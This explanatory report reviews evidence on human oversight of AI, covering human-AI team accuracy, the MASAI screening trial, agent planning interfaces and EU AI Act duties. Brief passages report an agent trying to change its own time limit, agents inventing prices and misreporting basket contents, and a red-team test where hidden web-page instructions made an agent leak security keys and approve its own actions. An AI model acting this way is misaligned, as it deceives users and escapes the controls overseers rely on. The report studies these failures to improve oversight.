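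One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks. When people looked for fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, a team with 69% accuracy settled about 60% of its disagreements correctly, and it would have had to settle 69% of them correctly to match the AI. When people classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI that was again right 73% of the time alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test this.

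In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The 2024 averages therefore mostly describe that one arrangement. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22 over the better of the two working alone, but that average comes from four results and could easily be chance.

The 2024 findings are also based on older AI systems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns that most of them were classifiers, which sort cases into categories, and that the experiments predate the leading language models.

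In October 2026, the same researchers published a new analysis limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and read papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. Much as before, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people or AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The newest models are probably underrepresented, because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear. The agents may also have made mistakes that the researchers missed, since they checked only 30 papers at each stage.

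The shortfall of 0.35 comes from only 54 experiments, while the comparison with people alone draws on 451. Most researchers therefore did not measure how well the AI performed alone, so their experiments can show that AI helps people but not whether people improve on the AI's results.

Teams in the new analysis did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The improvement over people working alone was larger when the AI gave explanations, though the 2024 analysis found no such effect. These comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

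Individual studies point in both directions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical research, describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. A newer, more accurate model would not necessarily have helped the doctors more, since they made so little use of GPT-4.

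In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed stock with suggestions from a standard ordering algorithm, which either went straight to them or first passed through a language model. The algorithm, the model and a person together scored about 10% higher than the algorithm with only a person or only the model, whichever did better. The task had only three test scenarios, but the gain across participants was much too large to be due to chance.

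People may also need time to learn to work with a particular AI system. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments often prevent this. A reviewer who never finds out which decisions were right can't learn where the AI is weak, so an experiment without feedback may underestimate what an experienced team could do.

### Routing cases and narrowing the options

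If people do badly when they give a second opinion on every case, an organisation can instead route each case to either the AI or a person. Researchers call this deferral, because the AI defers to the person on some cases. The simplest form sends people only the cases where the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, as some finance departments do with transactions. More elaborate versions also estimate whether the person is likely to do better, since a case that is hard for the AI may also be hard for the person. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) traces research on learning to defer to 2018.

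Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. It is confident about 800 and gets 780 of them right, but it gets only 120 of the other 200 right. If a person decides those 200 instead and is right on 80% of them, the team gets 940 right, with the person reviewing only a fifth of the cases. If the person also finds them hard and is right on only 55%, the team gets 890 right, which is worse than the AI alone.

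In a study by Xu and colleagues with more than 420 participants, routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so a confidence threshold did not identify its errors. The questions the threshold did select were also hard for people. On a set of questions where the model was least confident, people alone got 28.4% right and the model got 37.7%, so sending all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy.

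In another method, the AI narrows the options and a person chooses. A doctor might choose between two likely diagnoses instead of twenty. A statistical technique called conformal prediction can make the shortlist long enough to include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. A person who chooses only from that list can be right at most 95% of the time. To beat an AI that is right 90% of the time, they have to choose correctly in nearly 95% of the cases where the list includes the right answer.

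In another part of their experiment, Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%, but that lead is too small to be meaningful on a test set of only 122 questions. The gain came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the model's answer was wrong, people improved by only 5.3 percentage points, which could be chance. This second result matters more for oversight, because an overseer's job is to catch the AI's errors.

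Xu and colleagues also had the model split questions into parts and pass the parts it was unsure of to people. On the same hard questions, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 10 for factual questions that required a search, but it did not rise when the task was to detect deception. The parts seem to have covered what a conversation was about, which doesn't reveal whether someone in it is lying. Joint planning with an agent may suit tasks that can't be split better than a fixed division of labour.

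### Fewer readers for low-risk scans: the MASAI trial

A third method has at least one person review every case but varies the number of reviewers. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, although the vast majority of the women screened do not have cancer. The trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

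*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial that enrolled 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists read the image without the marks before turning them on.

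The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, and the researchers wanted it to influence them (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). People miss more cancers when cancer is rare, so readers may look harder at a batch they know is high-risk and raise fewer false alarms in one they know is low-risk. About 7% of the mammograms in the AI group scored 10, the highest score. In earlier studies with the same software, mammograms with that score accounted for 87 to 90% of the cancers found by screening. If this held in the trial, readers found cancer in about one in 13 of the highest-scoring mammograms and in fewer than one in 1,000 of the rest.

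| Result | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. They also found 23 more cancers at the earliest stage, before they invade surrounding tissue, some of which might never have caused harm.

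The last row of the table, interval cancers, was the trial's main outcome. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. A good screening programme should have few of these. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The estimate was 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported reading did not increase interval cancers by more than the accepted 20%, but it did not show that AI reduced them.

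Gommers and colleagues also report that screening with AI found 80.5% of known cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading. There were 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, so much of the difference of 65 probably consists of cancers that went undetected in the double-reading group. Later screenings may find some of those, and others may never cause symptoms. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have done harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

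MASAI is strong evidence that an organisation can use AI to focus radiologists' attention where it matters most. It can't show which part of the procedure helped, because the AI group had risk scores, marks and a different number of readers together. It also used one AI system, one type of scanner and mostly experienced radiologists. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless started using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

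The trial does not show that radiologists and AI together do better than AI alone, because it had no group in which AI decided alone. The radiologists do seem to have contributed. Under the protocol, they were to recall the women with the highest scores, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so an AI that recalled all of them would have recalled about 400 more. But an AI with a stricter threshold could have recalled fewer women, and nobody knows how many cancers it would have found.

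*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement, tested in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. Any mammogram the AI scored above a set risk level went to a meeting of radiologists, even if both readers had passed it. This saves no initial readings, but it stops the AI from influencing the readers, which helps keep their errors independent. A hospital short of radiologists has more reason to choose the MASAI procedure, while one that mainly wants to catch what its readers miss might prefer a third reader.

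### What people add when the AI is more accurate

A person who is less accurate than the AI on average may still have information that the AI lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. An observer who knows that the person has just broken a leg should overrule the formula, however accurate it usually is. Campagner and colleagues call such exceptions "broken leg" cases. In MASAI's AI group, 169 of the 1,110 recalls were for symptoms that women had reported, such as a lump. An AI that analyses only the images can't take these reports into account.

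An overseer who knows facts the AI lacks can be useful even if they miss most of its errors. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 loan decisions and gets 100 wrong. A loan officer overrules it only when they know something that is missing from the file. If they correct 15 errors and spoil two good decisions, accuracy rises from 90% to 91.3%, although the officer caught only 15% of the errors. But the officer may start to treat too many ordinary cases as exceptions. A lender can check for this by recording the reason for each override and later comparing the results with what the AI recommended.

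Accuracy studies can measure this contribution only if they give people the information they would have at work. An experiment in which the person and the AI see the same photograph removes the advantage of the person's extra information. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that where the AI is already stronger, people have repeatedly made the results worse unless someone carefully designed the collaboration. That conclusion covers the tasks researchers have studied, but a hospital where doctors talk to patients may get a different result.

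Values are harder to measure. An accuracy study can measure the number of false alarms at each threshold, but it can't determine how many healthy women a screening programme should recall to find one more cancer. The arithmetic above counted all errors equally, whereas a patient may consider a missed cancer far worse than an unnecessary second scan. Even MASAI's main test included such a judgement. Lång and colleagues explain that they allowed for up to 20% more interval cancers because they weighed these against the radiologists' workload.

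Xu and colleagues argue that people also have to judge whether an AI system's behaviour matches human intentions, especially in unfamiliar situations where the AI can't reliably work out what people want. There may be no agreed answer to score such a judgement against, but researchers can still measure whether people apply a value consistently, or whether patients share the priorities of the doctors who set a screening threshold. The need for these judgements doesn't mean a person should review every case, because a screening board can set a threshold once and revise it each year.

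Legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide. A defendant may object to a sentence chosen by software even if the software is more consistent than judges, because the law gives that power to a court. Surveys can show whether people accept a decision, but not whether it is legitimate, since people can accept an unfair procedure or reject a fair one. Legitimacy is a strong reason for human decisions in public bodies that use force or remove rights, and a much weaker one for a spam filter. The argument fails if the judge signs whatever the software recommends.

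Answerability means that someone can be called on to explain a decision, reconsider it and take responsibility for it. Sánchez contrasts a doctor's diagnosis, for which an identified, licensed person is accountable, with an AI system's output, for which responsibility is spread across developers, deployers and users. If a doctor and an AI system gave the same diagnosis, a study of accuracy would score them the same, but a harmed patient may be able to question only the doctor.

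Keeping a person for this reason can lead to more errors. If a reviewer lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%, as the coin flip did, the organisation makes 50 more errors in every 1,000 decisions. The organisation can measure that increase, but someone still has to decide whether having an identifiable decision-maker justifies it. Answerability may not require the reviewer. A lender could let the AI decide and appoint an officer who explains refusals, hears appeals and can reverse the result. Researchers could then measure how long appeals take and how often they succeed, though applicants who never learn why the lender refused them are unlikely to appeal.

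## Planning, steering and interrupting: oversight as joint work

An officer who hears appeals reviews a decision after it has been made. An AI agent takes many steps to reach a result, so someone who knows something the agent doesn't can also contribute before it starts and while it works.

### One task from goal to result

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype built for this kind of shared work. Its agents browse the web, write code and handle files, while the user can see and change what they do. Twelve people tried it on three tasks at once. In one, the agent had to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* scored the results of the same sessions and found that ten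 of the twelve completed answers to the aquarium question were wrong, although users had several chances to prevent this.

The user could state the goal and its limits more fully. Ticket prices vary by day and are different for Washington residents. Only the user knows where the family lives and whether it will go on a weekend, but the user mentioned neither in the request.

Users could revise the plan, which shows how the agent interpreted the request and what method it intends to use. A user who sees that the agent will take an aquarium's ticket prices from a travel site can send it to the aquarium's own site instead. But a step like "find the ticket prices" looks just as sensible if the agent goes on to make the prices up.

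Participants could answer the agent's questions. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington, and only two participants noticed, one of them because the agent raised it. A question like this settles an ambiguity just when it matters, but only if the agent detects it.

The other participant happened to be watching at the right moment. Interrupting can catch mistakes that the agent doesn't recognise, provided that someone is looking, and many participants wanted to do something else while the agent worked. (Neither of the two succeeded in getting the resident prices, so noticing the problem was not enough.)

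They could take over a step, such as entering card details or solving a CAPTCHA. Taking over also lets the person see the actual web page instead of the agent's description of it. In another task, a participant ordering food read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

Finally, they could check the result, which was their first chance to see whether the steps had produced a correct answer. In six sessions the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and three of those six participants noticed. If the agent had already bought the passes, even a perfect check would have come too late to prevent the purchase.

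### Configuration and guidance

Passi and Singh divide steering into configuration and guidance. Configuration sets boundaries: which folders and outside services the agent may use, how much computing time and how many tool calls it is allowed, and which actions need approval. Guidance directs the agent's work within those boundaries. A user can supply background, revise the plan, break a large job into small steps or provide part of the solution. In the aquarium task, "buy nothing without asking" is configuration and "we live in Seattle and go on Saturdays" is guidance.

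Guidance works only if the agent interprets it correctly, but a configured limit can hold even when the agent misunderstands the task, provided that something other than the agent enforces it. Separate enforcement matters because an agent may try to change its own limits, as The AI Scientist tried to do with its time limit. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing down everything an application's agents are permitted to do in a "behavioral envelope", along with checkpoints where work pauses for a person's permission or clarification. Separate software then enforces the envelope. The paper's prototype implements the main mechanisms, but it can't show whether people will write good envelopes.

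The main limit of steering is that users have to foresee what could go wrong. Someone who doesn't expect an agent to invent a ticket price will not think to forbid it. The biologists whom Passi and Singh observed argued over how much to put in a prompt. Their minimal prompt gave the agent a goal, the data and the desired output, and their maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. In one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. Because the biologists were testing agents, they also worried that a detailed prompt would give away the solution. Ordinary users wouldn't mind that, but they gain much less from delegating a task if they have to write out the whole method first.

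Foresight depends on knowing the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A model also rated the user's expertise at the task in each session. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce and catches the month-end case it gets wrong.

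On similar kinds of work, Anthropic found that 15% of novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the benefit therefore came from a working knowledge of the subject. When a session ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still achieved success backed by firm evidence.

These figures probably overstate the effect of expertise. The ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent more than it corrected them. A session that went badly for other reasons could therefore have made the user look like a novice. Passing tests is also imperfect evidence of success, though Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers treating it as a guarantee that code was correct.

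### How Magentic-UI divides the work

In Magentic-UI, a lead agent drafts the plan as a list of steps in plain language and assigns each step to a specialised agent or to the user. The user can edit the list, ask for changes or request a new plan, and work starts only once the user accepts the plan. After that, the user can pause the agents at any time and take control of their browser. The lead agent can ask the user for help, but its instructions are to try the other agents first.

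An action guard decides when to ask for approval. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. A click might be irreversible, so a language model decides whether each one needs approval. When the work is finished, the user can open the record of each step or ask follow-up questions.

Mozannar and colleagues measured the benefit of this arrangement on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, with a language model playing the user. Working alone, the system answered 30.3% of the questions correctly. When the simulated user had a person's written instructions for solving each question, the system answered 51.9% correctly and asked for help in only 10% of tasks. When the simulated user had no instructions but ran on a stronger model, the system answered 42.6% correctly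 and asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks.

The result suggests that a little help at the right moment greatly improves performance, but the first simulated user was unusually helpful. It read every plan and knew a method that worked. It also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the system had failed to produce one, so better steering doesn't account for all of the gain of 21.6 percentage points. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a stronger agent would need less help with questions like these.

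The 12 real participants often edited plans to add their own preferences. They generally found the system easy to use, though only 41.7% wanted to use it frequently. Several thought it was pointless to have to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Some wanted to answer approval requests by suggesting an alternative instead of saying yes or no, and some complained that the agent ignored their changes to the plan.

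Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks on the system, including web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded against the standard version. When the researchers switched off its protections, hidden instructions got the agent to send out private security keys, and even to log into its own interface and approve its own actions, in which case approval gives no protection. The standard version combined approvals with strict isolation from the user's files and accounts, so the test does not show how much the approvals contributed.

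Later work at Microsoft focused on the final check. In a second study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers then built a new interface around the checklist and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

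Other developers have extended joint planning. *Plover* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate a computer screen, in which users can edit the plan while the agent works. The system saves each version of the plan because participants in an earlier study had struggled to track changes. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) tests a prototype that lets users comment on one part of a plan or rearrange its structure. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), 24 people used a planning mode for spreadsheet agents, which improved their view of the collaboration, and Microsoft drew on the findings for a feature in Excel. However, people can enjoy planning with an agent without catching more of its errors. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) also warns that more opportunities to intervene do not always make collaboration easier.

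### When editing the plan helps and when it does harm

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment that separated the effect of planning from the effect of supervising the work. In it, 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions one by one, some could do both, and the rest neither. Three of the tasks began with a flawed plan and three with a correct one. The table gives the share of attempts that ended in a correct result.

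| Task | Neither | Correct actions only | Edit plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The plan for the currency exchanges put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Only participants who could edit the plan got this task right. The plan for the alarms needed no changes, and some participants made it worse. For the trip, the agent followed a good plan but tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which participants could fix only while the agent was carrying out the plan.

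The differences between the averages could be chance, and the agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. A modern agent would make fewer of these mistakes, and people would then have more chances to spoil a correct plan. The experiment gives a good reason to match a person's involvement to the likely error. Participants who edited every plan also reported more mental effort and frustration.

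### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026 to examine how people oversee an agent when they, rather than researchers, choose the controls. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for every action in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

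Anthropic also counted how often the agent stopped to ask for clarification. The agent did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

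Anthropic interprets the pattern as experienced users switching from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when it needs redirection. This is plausible, because approving every step of a long task is impractical and someone who has used an agent for months has a better idea of where it goes wrong.

The expertise report gives this reading some support. Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice, and the experts' sessions still succeeded more often. People can evidently give an agent more freedom without getting worse results. But that report measured knowledge of the task, while the autonomy study measured time spent with the tool, and someone in their 750th session can still be a novice at the task.

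The same records are also consistent with growing complacency. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one person said they checked an AI system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another rarely looked at what an agent was doing unless it wasn't working. Such people still interrupt when an agent visibly gets stuck. In the experiment that followed, programmers readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed, but often missed defects that didn't cause a visible failure. More interruptions could therefore mean only that visible problems have become more common.

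Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, about three of their nine interruptions per 100 turns supply missing context or corrections.

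Interruptions could also rise without any change in how carefully people watch. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by rejecting one, but once they turn on automatic approval they have to interrupt it, so the same objection is counted as an interruption instead of a rejection. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steered new users towards manual approval. It has since made auto mode the default for many users, so the same study might produce different results today.

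It isn't clear whether more interventions or fewer would be better, because the right number depends on how often the agent goes wrong. Among Anthropic's employees, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company presents this decline as a good sign too, and it may be right in both cases.

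Usage data cannot resolve this question because an interruption rate, like an approval rate, does not count unnoticed errors. A vigilant user who stops most of the agent's mistakes and a complacent one who interrupts only when the agent is slow can both interrupt 9% of turns. The rate at which Claude Code users reject plans, 39%, is ambiguous for the same reason.

Counts of the agent's questions have a similar weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. A user who gets used to questions may also take silence as a sign that all is well, but an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

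Even if the favourable reading is correct for programmers, it may not apply in other fields. Programmers can test code and review it before release. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it, and an overseer who steps in only when something looks wrong may step in too late.

### Can the person who made the plan check the result?

The main objection to joint work is that it makes the overseer less independent. If the user and the agent both forget that residents pay a different price, the user will confirm that the agent followed the plan and miss the mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that people become less independent of a machine as they work with it. In one study it cites, programmers who read an AI assistant's output adopted its assumptions. Their errors then overlap more with the AI's, which leaves less room for complementarity.

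Editing a plan did not make people more critical of it, although He and colleagues had expected it to. On the three tasks with flawed plans, participants' trust matched the quality of the plan in only 3 to 27% of cases, mostly because they trusted plans they should have doubted. On the alarm task, people who could edit the plan judged it less accurately than people who couldn't, probably because some had spoiled a correct plan and still trusted it.

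This supports the objection less than it first appears to, because people who had no part in the planning were about as bad at recognising the flawed plans. A plausible plan seems to have persuaded both groups. Something similar happened in the Microsoft study of summaries, where no participant had helped to make the plan. Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process. Keeping reviewers out of the planning is therefore not enough to make them independent, because they can pick up the agent's assumptions just by reading its plan.

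Supporters of joint work can reply that one person doesn't have to do both jobs. The person who needs the result can plan and steer, and a colleague who took no part can review it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends separating reviewers from builders, as IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems, already does. Passi and Singh want deployers to add team reviews and independent assessments to the controls that each user has.

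To protect this independence, the reviewer should see the original request before the plan. For a request about the price of an aquarium visit, the reviewer might first list age, residence and day of the week as factors, then notice that the plan ignores residence. This is a suitable use of cognitive forcing because the reviewer has a definite list to compare with the plan.

Review by a second person takes longer than review by the person who planned the task. Suppose a team runs 20 agent tasks a day. The planner can check a result in five minutes, but a colleague needs 15 because they first have to learn what the task was for. Checking all 20 takes planners an hour and 40 minutes in total and independent reviewers five hours. If the team sends only the four riskiest tasks to a colleague, independent review takes an hour, and the other 16 get only the planner's check.

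The reviewer also knows less about what the user wanted, and users change their minds as they work. When the agent found only five of six tuna recipes, one participant in the Magentic-UI sessions noticed but decided that five was probably enough. A reviewer who had seen only the original request, which asked for all of them, would have called that an error. Planners therefore have to record what they changed and why, which takes more of their time. The organisation also has to decide what the planner and the reviewer each check, or each may rely on the other. The planner can better judge whether the result serves its purpose, while the reviewer is better placed to question the assumptions behind it.

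An agent's actions may affect people who neither plan nor review its work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* distinguishes these people from the person or institution that delegates a task and the person who operates the agent. Suppose a clinic manager plans with an agent to move appointments to seven in the morning, and a colleague reviews the new schedule. Both may overlook the patients who depend on a bus that starts at eight. A second reviewer from the same office might miss the problem too, but the clinic could tell patients about the change before it takes effect and give them a way to object.

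## What laws require of human oversight, and of whom

A clinic that uses an agent to reschedule appointments can mostly decide for itself who oversees the agent and how, but the law limits that choice for some AI systems. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them, and requires deployers to appoint the overseers. Data protection laws in the EU, the United Kingdom and California apply to decisions rather than systems, and give people extra rights when a computer makes an important decision about them without real human involvement.

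These laws rest on different accounts of oversight. The AI Act mostly treats oversight as risk control, since the stated aim is to prevent or minimise harm and the Act rarely requires anyone to approve an individual output. Data protection law is closer to the approval account, because it depends on whether a person took part in each decision. An organisation can therefore comply with one law while breaching the other.

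### When the AI Act's duties begin

Nobody has to comply with the Act's rules on human oversight yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were behind schedule. The postponement took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

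The new dates depend on the type of system. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. A hiring tool falls in the first group, and the hospital's head-scan tool would normally fall in the second. The amendments also let the Commission limit some requirements for products whose own safety rules protect people equally well, so the hospital's duties could still change.

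Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company could buy a hiring tool in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and never come under Article 14. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify another gap. A system for a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if, for example, it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A tool that comments on marks a teacher has already given might qualify. The teacher may still defer to the tool, but the provider decides whether the exemption applies, and no authority checks that decision before the product goes on sale.

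Whether a system is high-risk depends more on its purpose than on how independently it acts. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. A coding agent normally would not be, even if it deletes a developer's files, so most of the permission prompts described earlier fall outside Article 14.

### Article 14, clause by clause

*Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, gives the amended text, which has five paragraphs. An inspector could observe a breach of some paragraphs much more easily than of others.

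Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. An inspector could easily fault a system that gave nobody a way to see or change what it was doing, but would find it much harder to fault one with a cluttered screen, because the Act doesn't define "effectively" or set a detection rate.

Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A hospital whose radiologists sign every report without reading the scans would not meet this aim, but an inspector could not tell that from the signatures alone.

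Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify ones for the deployer to carry out, or do both. An inspector can check whether the provider identified any measures, but whether they match the risk is a matter of judgement. The provider also has a financial reason to prefer an instruction such as "a qualified person should review each result" to a better interface, since the deployer pays for the reviewer.

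Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and to monitor it for anomalies. An inspector can read the manual and question the overseers. That might not reveal much about their ability to detect a failure like the one in the heart-sound trial.
- They must be able to remain aware of automation bias. An inspector can look for a warning in the instructions, but someone who can recite the definition may still accept a wrong output.
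- They must be able to interpret the output correctly. This is fairly easy to examine, for example by asking a loan officer what a score of 0.8 means and what it leaves out.
- They must be able to decide not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. An inspector can try the controls. It takes interviews and personnel records to learn whether managers punish people for using them.
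- They must be able to intervene or stop the system in a safe state. An inspector can press the button during a test. With an agent, the inspector also has to examine what it leaves behind, since an agent that stops halfway through moving patient records might leave some patients in neither database.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) turn several of these duties into checklist items, such as whether a stop button exists. They warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation could later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible.

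Paragraph 5 comes closest to requiring an approval queue. It covers remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose each checker confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm one in a hundred, but if the second checker copies the first, the rate stays at one in ten. An inspector can easily see whether two people confirmed a match, and two confirmations three seconds apart would be reason to doubt that the second person verified anything.

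The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is serious because a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2026 amendments did not change this wording, as the amended text in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. But the amendments did weaken a broader duty on providers and deployers, who once had to ensure that their employees knew enough about AI and now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

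An inspector can easily check whether a deployer has named an overseer. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough, but a chart doesn't show that the overseer has the necessary competence or authority. An inspector could learn more by asking for an example of a time when the overseer stopped the system and finding out how the managers responded.

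"Support" is the vaguest of the four requirements. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case, so it doesn't settle whether a well-trained reviewer with 500 cases a day has the necessary support. Inspectors could reasonably conclude that this reviewer lacks it, but they would have to argue that from the circumstances.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. An inspector can use emails and incident reports to show that a deployer knew of a danger and carried on. If the deployer never looked for problems, those records won't exist, and the inspector would have to show that it failed to monitor. Banks and other regulated financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial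 services law.

Breaches of the record-keeping duty are easy to observe. Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them, unless other laws provide otherwise. These logs might not show what the overseer looked at. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a user's post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, gives the example of the confidence score a clinician saw before overriding the AI.

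Article 26 also requires deployers to inform people when a system covered by Annex III makes or assists with decisions about them. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. An inspector can ask to see the notices.

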